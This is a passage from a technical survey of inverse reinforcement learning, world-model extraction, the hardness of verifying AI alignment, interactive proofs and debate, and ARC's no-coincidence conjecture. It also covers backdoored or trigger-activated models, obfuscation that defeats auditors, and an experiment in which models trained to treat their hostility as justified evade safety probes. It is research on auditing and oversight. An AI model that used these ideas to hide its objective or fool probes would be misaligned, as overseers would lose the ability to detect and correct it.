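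This bound is polynomial but very large. For 100 states, four actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9 and ε = δ = 0.1, it comes to about 150 billion demonstrations. In tests on a grid of 100 squares with β = 4 and two possible starting squares, the method needed about 50 demonstrations. The bound is for the worst case, and it covers only finding a good policy, so the observer may stop before it knows the reward.

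An observer who chooses starting points for demonstrations badly can do worse than one who chooses them at random. An earlier method chose the points where the expert's actions seemed most unpredictable. Bajgar and colleagues tested it on a grid with a "jail" square that the agent could never leave. All actions there were equally useless, so the expert chose among them at random, and the method kept selecting the jail and learned nothing from it. Bajgar and colleagues' own method found an optimal policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials.

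*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, November 2026) extended the guarantees to an observer who chooses the transition rules. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change the friction or mass of an object, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Earlier work showed that demonstrations under two sufficiently different sets of rules can be enough to remove the ambiguity, but did not show how to choose those rules. In this paper, the observer first cycles through all the available rules to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly chooses the rules under which the best behaviour depends most on the least certain parts of the reward.

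After n rounds, a policy based on the estimated reward falls short by an amount of order 1/n, ignoring logarithmic factors, under any of the available rules. The number of sets of rules does not affect this rate, but it does affect the limit on the length of the first phase. In experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives to learn an equally transferable reward. The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knows how random the expert's choices are. If the second assumption is wrong, the guarantee weakens in proportion to how far the expert falls short of the assumed behaviour.

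All these methods assume the observer knows the planner, whether it is optimal or noisy. Without that assumption, the ambiguity Armstrong and Mindermann describe remains, no matter how many environments the observer tries.

### Extracting a world model from a policy

Planning derives a policy from a goal and a model of the world, and IRL infers the goal from the policy and the model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers the remaining case, in which an observer recovers the model from the policy and the goal. A world model here means an estimate of every transition probability.

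Their agent accepts instructions, and the observer questions it by offering alternatives. Suppose a robot can press a button that opens a door with some probability p. The observer gives it a goal with two parts, either of which counts as success:

- move left first, then press the button 20 times and have the door open at most k times
- move right first, then press the button 20 times and have the door open more than k times

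The robot cannot affect how often the door opens, so it can only pick the more likely alternative. If p is 0.35, the chance of at most six openings is 42% and the chance of at most seven is 60%. A competent robot therefore moves right when k is 6 and left when k is 7. The observer sees the switch at 7 out of 20 and estimates p as 0.35. The observer does the same for every other transition, without looking inside the robot.

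The theorem covers agents that are far from perfect. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals that the agent can chain together, and suppose that it always succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The error in the estimate of p is then at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For p = 0.35, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is 0.07. Since the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, halving it requires chains about four times as long. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the next state need not have any model to extract.

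One experiment tested a simplified version of the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals of every length, which violates the theorem's assumption. The average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so in a small world the method seems to work if the agent does well on average.

In the original proof, the robot's goal written out in full lists every acceptable sequence of openings and failures, which for 20 presses means more than a million sequences. This is a drawback for an observer with limited time. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses only two sequences per question. The observer can ask the robot to choose between one opening and two failures in a row, then between one opening and three failures in a row. If p is 0.35, the robot chooses two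 failures (a 42% chance) over one opening, but one opening over three failures (a 27% chance). These two answers place p between 0.32 and 0.38. With longer sequences, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original proof.

Cifuentes also extends the original method to agents that act randomly, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that cannot see the whole state. The second extension requires goals about the true state of the world, because an agent whose goals concern only its observations can be optimal without knowing what produces them.

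An observer with access to more than behaviour may need only a few goals. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) extracts world models from an agent's Q-values, its internal estimates of each action's long-run value. Four goals were enough for an accurate model of a simulated two-jointed arm. Agents that earned more reward also had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

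### How much of the model an observer can trust

In principle, the theorem of Richens and colleagues allows an arbitrarily accurate model if the agent keeps its failure rate below some fixed level for goals of any length. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that no agent can do this if it is suboptimal and its choices depend only on the current state and goal. For any failure rate below 1, such an agent fails more often than that on some sufficiently long goal.

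Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. If the agent passes the test for a transition, the error in the estimate for that transition is of order 1/n plus a term proportional to δ. In one comparison at n = 100, the older bound allowed an error of 5.3 percentage points and the new one 0.67. They also ran an agent in a maze with 625 squares. It reliably fetched a key and reached a door when both lay at transitions that had passed the test, but often went in circles when they lay at transitions that had failed.

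The test requires the true transition probability, or a good estimate of it, so it can confirm that an agent understands something the observer already understands, but it cannot reveal new facts about the world. Lu and colleagues prove that some outside check of this kind is necessary. If an agent does badly at a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour counts as doing well, and an observer who saw only the behaviour might take that model for the real one.

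### Why the goal stays hidden when the model is unknown

An observer who knows neither the goal nor the model cannot use one method to get the input for the other, because extracting a model requires a known goal and IRL requires a known model.

For example, suppose the robot's button really opens the door 35% of the time, but the robot believes the figure is 65%. It follows its instructions, and its choices switch at k = 13. A second robot knows the true figure, but when its instructions mention openings, it counts the presses that leave the door shut. It expects 65% of presses to count, so its choices also switch at 13. Both robots then press the button 20 times. No number of these questions will tell them apart, even though only the first has the intended goal. An observer who assumes that the robot follows instructions will conclude that it believes 65%, while one who assumes that its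 beliefs are accurate will conclude that it wants the door to stay shut.

Richens and colleagues describe a variant of their theorem that recovers the agent's beliefs, whether or not they are true. The agent must act nearly optimally according to its own model, and the observer must still know its goal. An auditor could try to combine the two methods by extracting the agent's beliefs from tasks in which it follows instructions, then using those beliefs to infer its objective in other tasks. This would work only if the agent really pursued the instructed goals in the first set of tasks and kept the same beliefs in the second. An auditor who suspects a hidden objective cannot assume that the first condition holds.

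## Checking a stated objective, alone or with an untrusted prover

An auditor who cannot work out an agent's objective may still be able to check a proposed one. The developer might state the reward the agent should maximise, or the agent might describe its own goal. In a small world whose rules the auditor knows, they can check whether the policy is optimal for that reward with one pass through the Bellman equations. In Murphy's column of five squares, this takes only three comparisons, one for each square where the agent has a choice.

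In a larger world, this check can be intractable even if the agent moves only once. Suppose an agent can either do nothing and earn ½, or set 300 switches and earn 1 if the setting makes a certain formula true and 0 otherwise. Doing nothing is optimal exactly when no setting makes the formula true. To refute the claim that an agent that does nothing is optimal, someone needs only one setting that makes the formula true, which anyone could check quickly. Confirming the claim means ruling out all 2³⁰⁰ settings. This problem belongs to the class coNP, in which every "no" answer has a short proof checkable in polynomial time.

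### Proving that a network never misbehaves

Recent work on verifying alignment mostly studies the simpler question of whether a policy ever produces a forbidden output. In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) calls a policy perfectly safe if it does no harm on any input, and proves that checking this is coNP-complete. The proof turns a Boolean formula into a policy that takes a setting of the formula's variables as input and does harm exactly when the formula is false, so the policy is safe only if the formula is true for every setting.

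The theorem also covers very small error rates. One bad input out of 2ᵐ is an error rate of 2⁻ᵐ, so asking whether the rate is below some smaller threshold is the same as asking whether it is zero. The proof does not support Yao's conclusion that real safety standards, such as one failure in a billion, are in the intractable range. One in a billion is smaller than 2⁻ᵐ only if m is at most 29, and a computer can try all 2²⁹ inputs, about 537 million. For longer inputs, it may be hard to decide exactly whether the error rate is below the threshold, but about 20 billion random tests would distinguish a rate below one in a billion from a rate above two in a billion with more than 95% reliability.

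Random tests are also limited, because real inputs may differ from test inputs and the agent may recognise the difference. Yao defends the focus on the worst case by arguing that a capable optimiser with the wrong goal will seek out edge cases. That is a good reason to distrust averages, but it is a claim about how such agents behave, which the theorem neither depends on nor supports.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) defines alignment more generally, as any score that depends only on the system's output for each input. Deciding whether the score is high enough over all inputs is NP-hard for feedforward networks, which pass information through a fixed series of layers. This result builds on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple linear conditions on such a network's outputs is NP-complete. For systems that can run any program, the problem is undecidable,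 which means that no algorithm always gives the right answer, however long it runs.

The undecidability follows from Rice's theorem. Suppose a verifier could tell whether any given program ever does harm. For any program P, one could build an agent that runs P and does harm if and only if P finishes. The verifier's answer would then show whether P finishes, which Alan Turing proved no general method can decide. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly defines alignment as a set of acceptable computable functions and requires a verifier that works on every program.

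Undecidability does not apply to present language models. Agarwal notes that a model with a fixed context window and finite numerical precision cannot run every program, so only the NP-hardness result applies to it. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) similarly argues that a finite stack of layers always finishes, so its alignment is decidable, though still intractable. One could in principle try every input, but there are far too many. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites a proof that verifying simple properties of one idealised kind of transformer can take exponential memory, but cautions that these worst-case results do not imply that every restricted system is hard to verify.

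Agarwal's other theorem is that a polynomial-time verifier that never approves a misaligned system must reject some aligned ones. In Agarwal's example, a system outputs 1 when its input, a number between 0 and 1, exceeds a threshold θ. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier that tests no inputs in that range cannot tell them apart.

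This argument assumes that the verifier only asks questions. A verifier with the system's full description could read θ. Even without that description, a verifier that knows the standard could ask for the output at 0.05, which settles every case except θ = 0.05 exactly. Agarwal derives a minimum gap in coverage of 1/(2(n + 1)) after n questions, but the derivation lets the standard vary after the verifier has chosen its questions. The theorem therefore limits what a verifier can learn by asking questions, much like Santos-Grueiro's result on agents that behave differently outside the tests.

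Together, the two theorems imply that no verifier can be fast, approve every aligned system and reject every misaligned one, though any two of these are possible. Exhaustive solvers are slow, and a verifier that approves everything fails to reject misaligned systems. Agarwal demonstrates the third option, a fast verifier that rejects every misaligned system but may fail to approve an aligned one. The example is a network of 32 hidden neurons, trained to output at least 0.5 everywhere in a square of inputs. A fast method that calculates limits on each neuron's value approved smaller squares covering up to 49% of the area, but could not approve those covering 64% or more. The network was right on only 95% of a test grid, so it may have broken the rule somewhere, in which case the method was right not to approve the whole square.

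Even a perfect verifier of this kind would certify the policy's behaviour but not its objective, because a harmful objective combined with a planner that gets every decision wrong can also produce harmless behaviour.

### A certificate for the hidden bit

The observer might get help from a prover, a person or machine with information or computing power that the observer lacks. The prover supplies a certificate, extra data that the observer can check without trusting the prover. In Yao's problem, a harmful input is a certificate that the policy is unsafe. No known scheme gives every safe policy a short certificate of safety, and if one existed, NP and coNP would be equal, which most complexity theorists doubt.

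Kosoy's encryption game is easier in this respect because a short certificate exists for every value of α. In the earlier three-bit example with β = 1, the Teacher opened y₁ and left y₂ = 100 closed. The prover reveals that y₂ encrypts the string 011, and the observer then does the following.

1. It encrypts 011 with the public key b₂ and gets 100, which matches y₂.
2. It computes the dot product of 011 with the posted string t₂ = 011, which is 0.
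3. It uses the fact that an optimal Teacher always leaves a ciphertext with dot product 1 − α closed, and concludes that α = 1.

A prover who lied about the string would fail at step 1, even with unlimited computing power, because no other string encrypts to 100. The observer needs only one encryption and one dot product, however long the strings are. The Teacher, who chose the strings, and the Gamemaster, who has the private keys, can both easily supply the certificate.

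Step 3 depends on an assumption about the Teacher that no encryption scheme can guarantee. Certificates from several episodes can partly test it. If the Teacher opened ciphertexts at random, the closed one would have a dot product of α in about a quarter of episodes, whereas an optimal Teacher never leaves such a ciphertext closed. Occasional mistakes do little damage. If the Teacher chose wrongly in a tenth of the episodes with β = 1, about 95% of the certificates would still indicate the right value. But the certificates cannot rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's sign reversal, which would make the observer's answer the opposite of the correct one.

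A prover can also help with Blokpoel's agents, whose behaviour encodes a logical formula. The prover names a combination of goals, and the observer checks that an agent with those goals would have taken every observed action. This shows that the goals fit the behaviour, but not that they are the only ones that do. Showing that would mean ruling out every other combination, and claims of that kind have no known short certificates in general.

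### Proofs by questioning

An observer who can question the prover can check claims that have no known short certificate. In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on work by Lund, Fortnow and others, proved that one untrusted prover can convince a polynomial-time observer of any true statement in PSPACE. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes NP and coNP. The theorem is usually called IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs.

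To see how the questioning works, suppose a policy reads two bits, x and y, and does harm if "x and y and not x" is true. This formula is never true, although with 300 variables it might be impossible to tell by looking. Replacing "and" with multiplication and "not x" with 1 − x turns the formula into xy(1 − x). The number of harmful inputs is the sum of this expression over every setting of x and y to 0 or 1. The prover claims that the sum is 0.

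1. The prover adds up the cases y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x(1 − x). The observer checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 0.
2. The observer picks a random number for x, say 7, at which x(1 − x) is −42. The prover must now justify that figure, and sends the original expression with x = 7, which is −42y. The observer checks that its values at y = 0 and y = 1 add up to −42.
3. The observer picks a random number for y, say 3, and evaluates the original expression itself. It gets 7 × 3 × (1 − 7) = −126, which matches −42 × 3.

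If a harmful input existed, the prover would have to send at least one wrong expression. A wrong expression can match the right one at only a few numbers, so a number chosen at random from a large range almost always exposes it. The full protocol does the arithmetic modulo a large prime. With m variables, this takes m rounds of questions, whereas checking every input takes 2ᵐ evaluations.

In the last step, the observer evaluates the formula at x = 7, which is not a possible value of a bit. The observer can do this with a mathematical description of both the policy and what counts as harm, but not if the only way to find out whether an outcome is harmful is to ask a person. A person can judge a situation in which a patient is or is not allergic to a drug, but not one in which the allergy equals 7. Theorists call such a source of answers an oracle. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways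 to Human-AI Alignment*, argues for this reason that IP = PSPACE doesn't carry over to proofs that rely on human judgement.

The objection is correct for a single prover. With an oracle that gives random answers, a single prover almost certainly cannot prove every claim in PSPACE. Human judgement isn't random, so another protocol might exploit its structure, but the classical proof doesn't provide one.

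### Two provers who compete

Two competing provers avoid this problem. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human judge. One can write any problem in PSPACE as a game in which the players take turns and the answer is "yes" if the first player can force a win. This theorem holds with any oracle. The debaters play the game, and the judge looks only at the final position, which is an ordinary situation that a person can judge. A debate about whether a policy is safe takes one move. The opponent names an input on which it claims the policy does harm, and the judge looks at what the policy does with it.

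The guarantee holds only if the debaters play optimally. *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* compares several ways of supervising AI by the hardest problems they could solve under optimal play. It notes that debate is much weaker, reaching only NP, if one counts just what a polynomial-time human can verify. A commenter objected that no physical machine can be expected to play optimally in games this hard. For example, if an agent misbehaves only when given a secret password, the opponent will almost certainly fail to find it, and the judge will hear no objection to the claim that the agent is safe. Nayebi adds that the judge's answers must be correct and unbiased.

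In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges and identified a further difficulty, the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose x is the product of two large primes and a dishonest debater claims that x is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to √x into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. An honest opponent can use a fast test to show that x is not prime, so they know one of the ten claims is false. But finding which one means factoring x. If the opponent picks a range at random, the dishonest debater divides that range into ten more, and the opponent will probably never reach the error.

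The same thing could happen in a debate about an agent's objective. Both debaters might have good evidence that the agent misbehaves on some input without being able to find that input. One remedy is to make the debaters write out the whole argument in a form people can check. Nayebi points out that this excludes tasks an AI can do efficiently but cannot justify in a polynomial-length argument.

### Prover-estimator debate

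*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the opponent's job from finding the false subclaim to estimating how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover, Alice, still divides her claim into q subclaims, and the estimator, Bob, gives a probability for each. Alice then picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate continues with that subclaim, and in the last round human judgement settles a basic claim. Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she has its direction right, and loses if she has it wrong.

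Alice gains little from an error that neither she nor Bob can find. In the example with primes, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 10% chance of containing a factor. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is, she will usually pick a range without one, and Bob's estimate will be only 10 percentage points too high. If she divides that range into ten more, he can give each a 1% chance.

An honest Alice might lose in the same way, because Bob can give low probabilities to true subclaims. The protocol therefore requires her argument to be ρ-stable, meaning that whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, even if the errors are correlated. Suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two thirds of them appear to. The conclusion is wrong only if at least a quarter of those studies don't support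 the drug, which has a probability of at most 4ε, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion instead needs all q subclaims, the errors could occur in separate cases, so their probabilities would add up to qε and ρ is q.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees for a debate with d levels of subclaims:

- An honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and whose argument is ρ-stable earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does.
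- If Alice is dishonest, a Bob with somewhat more computing power can limit her average reward to 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error η.

So if training reaches an equilibrium in which Bob responds as well as possible to Alice's strategy, and the conditions on her arguments hold for nearly all questions, Alice will answer nearly all of them correctly. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice doesn't require stability. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it, so a rejection isn't evidence that the claim is false. An earlier version of the paper defined stability with conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error, and the July 2026 version corrects it by limiting how often each subclaim, considered separately, is wrong.

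The stability requirement is a problem for the obvious argument that an agent never does harm, which divides the agent's inputs into ranges and claims that each range is safe. The conclusion depends on every subclaim, so ρ equals q. The bound on Bob's computation grows in proportion to 1/η², and η has to be smaller than 1/ρ^(d+1) for the guarantees to be useful. Bob may therefore need about q^(2(d+1)) steps, more than the qᵈ needed to check every basic claim directly. The human still judges only one basic claim, but the debate saves no computation. Debate is better suited to claims about what an agent usually does, since these resemble the example of the studies. However, such a claim could be true of an agent that does harm only in response to a rare trigger.

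Debate also cannot settle a question that the facts leave open. If one debater defended a reward and planner that fit the behaviour, and the other defended the same pair with both signs reversed, neither could point to an action that refutes the other. The judge's verdict would be only as reliable as the judge's assumption about how the agent plans.

### Agreeing on many objectives

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) calculates how much communication humans and AIs need to agree on a long list of objectives. N agents, some human and some AI, start with different beliefs and exchange messages about M objectives. Each objective assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every possible state of a task. The agents agree when, with high probability, their expected values for each objective differ by at most ε.

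In the worst case, any method needs a number of bits of order

M N² log(1/ε).

This is a limit on information, so it applies even to agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and recommends choosing a small set of objectives. But the bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous. For ten agents, 1,000 objectives and an accuracy of 0.01, the bound is about 660,000 bits, ignoring constant factors, which is less than 100 kilobytes.

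The number of possible states can be a greater obstacle. For perfectly rational agents, Nayebi gives a method that needs at most a number of messages of order

M N² D + M³ N⁷ / (ε²δ²),

where D is the number of states and δ is the allowed chance of failure. D can be astronomically large even for a task with a short description. A lower bound that also grows with D applies to a narrower group of methods, in which the agents first work out a shared set of starting beliefs and each bit of a message can change the odds by only a limited factor.

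Agents with limited computing power face much larger bounds. Nayebi calculates a bound of about 10 to the power of 10¹³ basic operations even for two agents who start with the same beliefs, discuss one objective and accept an error of ½. This is an upper bound for one method, so it does not show that agreement has to take that long. A separate lower bound covers methods in which the agents estimate each other's beliefs by sampling. If two agents' beliefs differ by a small amount ν, such a method can need about 1/ν samples to detect the difference, or a billion if the difference is one in a billion. It therefore takes many samples to find rare but dangerous situations, whichever objective the agents are discussing.

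These bounds don't measure how hard it is to discover what an AI wants. Two agents can agree closely on how well an outcome serves a stated objective while one of them pursues something else. Nayebi's basic model also assumes that agents report their expectations honestly, but an agent with a reason to hide its objective could reach agreement on every listed objective and then pursue a different one.

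## Whether training produces the hard cases

Theorists designed Kosoy's game, Blokpoel's agents and the obfuscated programs to be hard. Training, by contrast, usually uses gradient descent, which changes a network's weights in many small steps, each meant to improve its score. One can accept every hardness theorem and still doubt that this process produces anything like the hard examples.

### The dispute over worst cases

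The comments under *IRL is hard* argue both sides. One critic argued that computational complexity stops people in practice only when somebody wants it to, as when they encrypt a message. The critic cited the success of satisfiability solvers and the problem of finding the shortest route through a list of cities, which is NP-hard. People usually need only a fairly short route, and programs can find one. Another commenter compared Kosoy's result with theorems that no agent can be intelligent in every environment. The commenter argued that an environment can defeat a capable agent only by acting like a smarter opponent trying to make it fail, and that few environments are like that.

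Kosoy replied that complexity stops people all the time. A program that solved any satisfiability problem in practical time would almost fully automate electronic and mechanical design, prove mathematical theorems and solve protein folding. Progress since 2016 supports the critics on this point. AI systems now predict the shapes of most proteins and prove major theorems, although nobody has found a fast general method for satisfiability. The proteins and theorems people cared about seem to have had structure that the worst cases lack. Problems chosen for their hardness, such as factoring large numbers, have generally remained harder to solve.

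Kosoy used Impagliazzo and Levin's result on average-case hardness to argue that hard instances are not unusual, and that a problem has to be special to avoid them. But many distributions are special. One example is a distribution over formulas with 1,000 variables and 100 clauses in which no variable appears twice. Setting one variable in each clause satisfies any such formula. Gradient descent also draws from a special distribution, since it favours networks that score well. Nobody has shown whether this makes the networks' objectives easier or harder to recover.

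Kosoy also challenged the critics to define a natural class of environments that excludes the encryption game but still contains other agents about as complex as the learner. A critic answered that no such definition was necessary. Banning encryption would not be natural, because any agent with ordinary software can encrypt. A better candidate would be environments that respond to the agent's actions but contain no independent information about its objective. This class excludes Kosoy's game, whose Gamemaster has to know α, but still includes Blokpoel's agents, whose goals are hard to infer even though nothing in their environment is designed to hide them. The critics would therefore need a further restriction, perhaps on how many goals an agent has or how those goals combine.

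Kosoy's last argument was that, in AI safety, whoever claims that the bad environment is exceptional should have to prove it. Kosoy reasoned that the first counterexample found is usually the most adversarial, because it is the easiest to prove, so its artificiality does not show that ordinary cases are easy. This burden of proof is a sensible rule for deciding whether to rely on a method, but it gives no reason to think that a typical trained agent's objective is hard to recover from its behaviour.

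### What a partly recovered objective is worth

Kosoy did not expect typical cases to be as bad as the game, and guessed that IRL would usually extract some but not all of the important information about an objective. Kosoy thought missing the rest could still be disastrous, citing the "fragility of value", the thesis that small errors in what an AI values may have catastrophic consequences.

Suppose an assistant has learned that its user wants fast service but not that the user also wants privacy. One plan scores 10 for speed and 10 for privacy, and another scores 10.1 for speed and 0 for privacy. The assistant picks the second plan, giving up all the privacy for slightly more speed. It has learned half of the objective correctly, but optimising harder for speed may lead it to sacrifice more privacy.

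An auditor can make better use of partial knowledge. Finding one harmful component of an agent's objective is enough to reject the agent, but approving it requires confidence that there are none. If an objective has 20 components and a method recovers each one independently with 90% probability, the method finds a given harmful component 90% of the time but recovers the whole objective only 12% of the time. The 90% figure holds only if the harmful component is no harder to recover than the others, which may be false if the agent benefits from hiding it.

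### Whether gradient descent can hide an objective

Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, summarises the critics' point as "SGD is not a cryptographer", where SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the standard version of the method. A good argument for this uses pseudorandom functions, which use a secret key to produce outputs that look random to any polynomial-time observer without the key. If developers label training examples with such a function, gradient descent can't teach a network the function from those examples alone, without the key. Gradient descent runs in polynomial time, so if it produced a network that predicted the labels of new examples, it would have broken the function.

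A network could still become hard to read in other ways. Training does little to constrain how a network responds to inputs unlike any in its training data, so those responses might be hard to predict even if nothing selected for that. An agent that can write and run code can also use an existing encryption program, so gradient descent doesn't need to invent encryption. A capable agent with a reason to hide its objective could therefore be the designer that the critics say hardness needs. Christiano and colleagues take an intermediate position, suggesting that ordinary training might obfuscate a network in a looser sense.

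Haralambiev hypothesises that safety training can itself obscure a model's aims. Some detectors, called probes, search a network's internal activity for signs that the model is hiding something it represents as wrong. If training rewards coherence and penalises obvious deception, it may favour models that treat their harmful behaviour as justified, and these would have no internal conflict for a probe to detect.

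The experiment was small, and its final analysis covers two open models, with 7 billion and 4 billion parameters. Haralambiev made two versions of each that behaved almost identically, both hostile when asked about one topic and normal otherwise. According to the paper, the probes detected one version more than 95% of the time and almost always missed the other, which was trained to treat its hostility as justified. But one of the probes raised many false alarms. In the larger model, it flagged the harmless original between 33% and 83% of the time, depending on which layers it read, and the "justified" version between 21% and 67% of the time. That probe could not distinguish the "justified" version from the harmless original, but it was a poor detector to begin with. Haralambiev also trained both versions deliberately, so the experiment does not show that ordinary safety training has this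 effect.

The paper also includes a theorem that no polynomial-time observer can predict which inputs trigger the bad behaviour noticeably better than by guessing if a pseudorandom function determines them. The experiment doesn't test this, because its triggers are questions about the chosen topic, which anyone can recognise. Haralambiev extends the theorem to probes because a network computes its internal activity in polynomial time, but the extension doesn't follow. The network's weights contain the key, and the network has to compute whether an input is a trigger in order to respond differently to it, so its activity may contain the answer in plain form. Hiding the answer from someone who can read the network requires something stronger, such as the obfuscation in Christiano and colleagues' proof.

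### The no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research group that looks for mathematical explanations of neural networks, has a more precise reason for optimism. It starts from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics happens for a reason. For example, each digit seems to make up about 10% of the decimal expansion of π. If the digit 3 made up 11%, mathematicians would expect an explanation, even if they could not prove it.

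Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle*, published in February 2025, turns this into a conjecture about circuits. A reversible circuit has only gates that can be undone, so different inputs always give different outputs. For a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, the "coincidence" is that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros.

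For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,024 would. The chance that none does is about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. But a circuit that flips every bit has the property for an obvious reason, since it turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that some polynomial-time verifier can check such reasons. The verifier receives a circuit and a piece of advice, and it has to meet two conditions:

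- For every circuit with the property, some advice of polynomial length makes the verifier accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice makes it accept.

Deciding whether a circuit has the property is coNP-hard, as is deciding whether a policy ever does harm. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, the conjecture would amount to claiming that NP = coNP, which is doubtful. ARC's conjecture is weaker because the verifier may accept some circuits that lack the property.

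The concession matters for safety. A circuit might leave its first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n with no visible pattern. Such a circuit would be expected to produce about one output ending in n zeros, so the chance of none is about 37%. Because the verifier has to accept every circuit that has the property, ARC expects it to accept any circuit with this structure, even though about 63% of them would lack the property. If outputs ending in zeros stood for catastrophic actions, the advice would show only that an absence of such actions was unsurprising, not that the circuit was safe.

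ARC cares about the conjecture because trained networks also have surprising properties, such as making far fewer errors on their training data than random networks do. If every such property has an explanation that a computer can check, an auditor might use the explanation to predict when the network will stop behaving well. ARC does not require that people understand these explanations. If the conjecture proved false, ARC might stop believing that networks can be explained in this way and change its research direction.

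The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes a version about neural networks. One kind of network has random weights, while the other produces at least one positive output for every input. An input that made all the outputs negative would represent a disaster. The question is whether a short certificate can show that a network is of the second kind. Aaronson is sceptical, and suspects that when a network has such an unlikely property, the reason may by default be inscrutable.

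ARC formulated the conjecture in 2023, and a version of *A computational no-coincidence principle* posted for discussion says that ARC had not worked on it directly for a while. ARC suspects that even if the conjecture is true, it could never be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (March 2025) showed that a plausible extra assumption would strengthen the conjecture.

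Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that explanations exist. Suppose someone obfuscates a safe program. The original program and the random choices used to obfuscate it could serve as advice, because a verifier could repeat the obfuscation, confirm that the result matches, and examine the original. An auditor with only the obfuscated program would have no fast way to find this advice.

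*Returning to ARC*, written in 2026 by the group's returning executive director, considers it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but puts the chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it at "less than 50-50". Mathematicians have found and explained thousands of phenomena by hand, so perhaps gradient descent, which finds complicated behaviours in networks, could find their explanations too. If public-key encryption is secure, however, explaining is much harder than finding for some programs, because a computer can quickly generate a key pair but cannot feasibly recover the private key from the public one. The hope of explaining what gradient descent finds therefore depends on gradient descent being unlike key generation, as the critics of Kosoy's result also assume. The post estimates that ARC has about a 10% chance of achieving its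 most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

### How much the training history helps

A developer may have a full record of how a network was trained, and Christiano and colleagues suggested that this record might help an auditor as a key would. Aaronson relays a question from Eric Neyman, a researcher at ARC, about properties that depend only on a network's final weights but may be easy to compute only with the training record. Since that record can be enormous, Neyman asks whether there is always a short digest of it, not much longer than the weights, that makes the same properties easy to compute.

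Aaronson's possible counterexample uses the arithmetic behind RSA encryption. In a small version, the training record is a long number x, and the trained "model" is the remainder when 2ˣ is divided by 33.

1. If x is 1,234,567, the model is 29.
2. An auditor wants to know the remainder when 5ˣ is divided by 33. The answer is 14, and the number 29 is enough to determine it.
3. With x, the auditor can compute 14 quickly by repeated squaring. Without x, the auditor has to find an exponent that gives 29, which nobody knows how to do efficiently when 33 is replaced by a suitable number hundreds of digits long.
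4. A digest would work as well as x. The remainders repeat every 20 steps, and x leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 20, so 5⁷ gives the same answer, 14.

The 20 comes from the prime factors of 33, since (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20. If the factors are large and unknown, the auditor has no known way to compute this digest, or any other short digest that works, even with the whole record. A quantum computer could factor the number, so the example would fail if the auditor had one. The example is also only a candidate, because nobody has proved that the auditor can't find another short digest that works.

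If trained networks behave like this example, a developer who keeps the weights but discards the record can no longer answer some questions whose answers the weights determine. A summary written during training might not be enough to answer them either. But Neyman's question covers all efficiently computable functions, and gradient descent on real data may produce only the easy ones.

### Experiments on trained models

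Experiments can show whether a method finds an objective, but they do not measure computational hardness directly. They usually cover a few networks of fixed size, so they reveal little about how running time grows with size. A method's failure does not establish hardness, because the data may not determine the objective or a better method may exist. When a method succeeds, the researchers have often supplied a short list of possible objectives, which removes the search that makes Blokpoel's problem hard.

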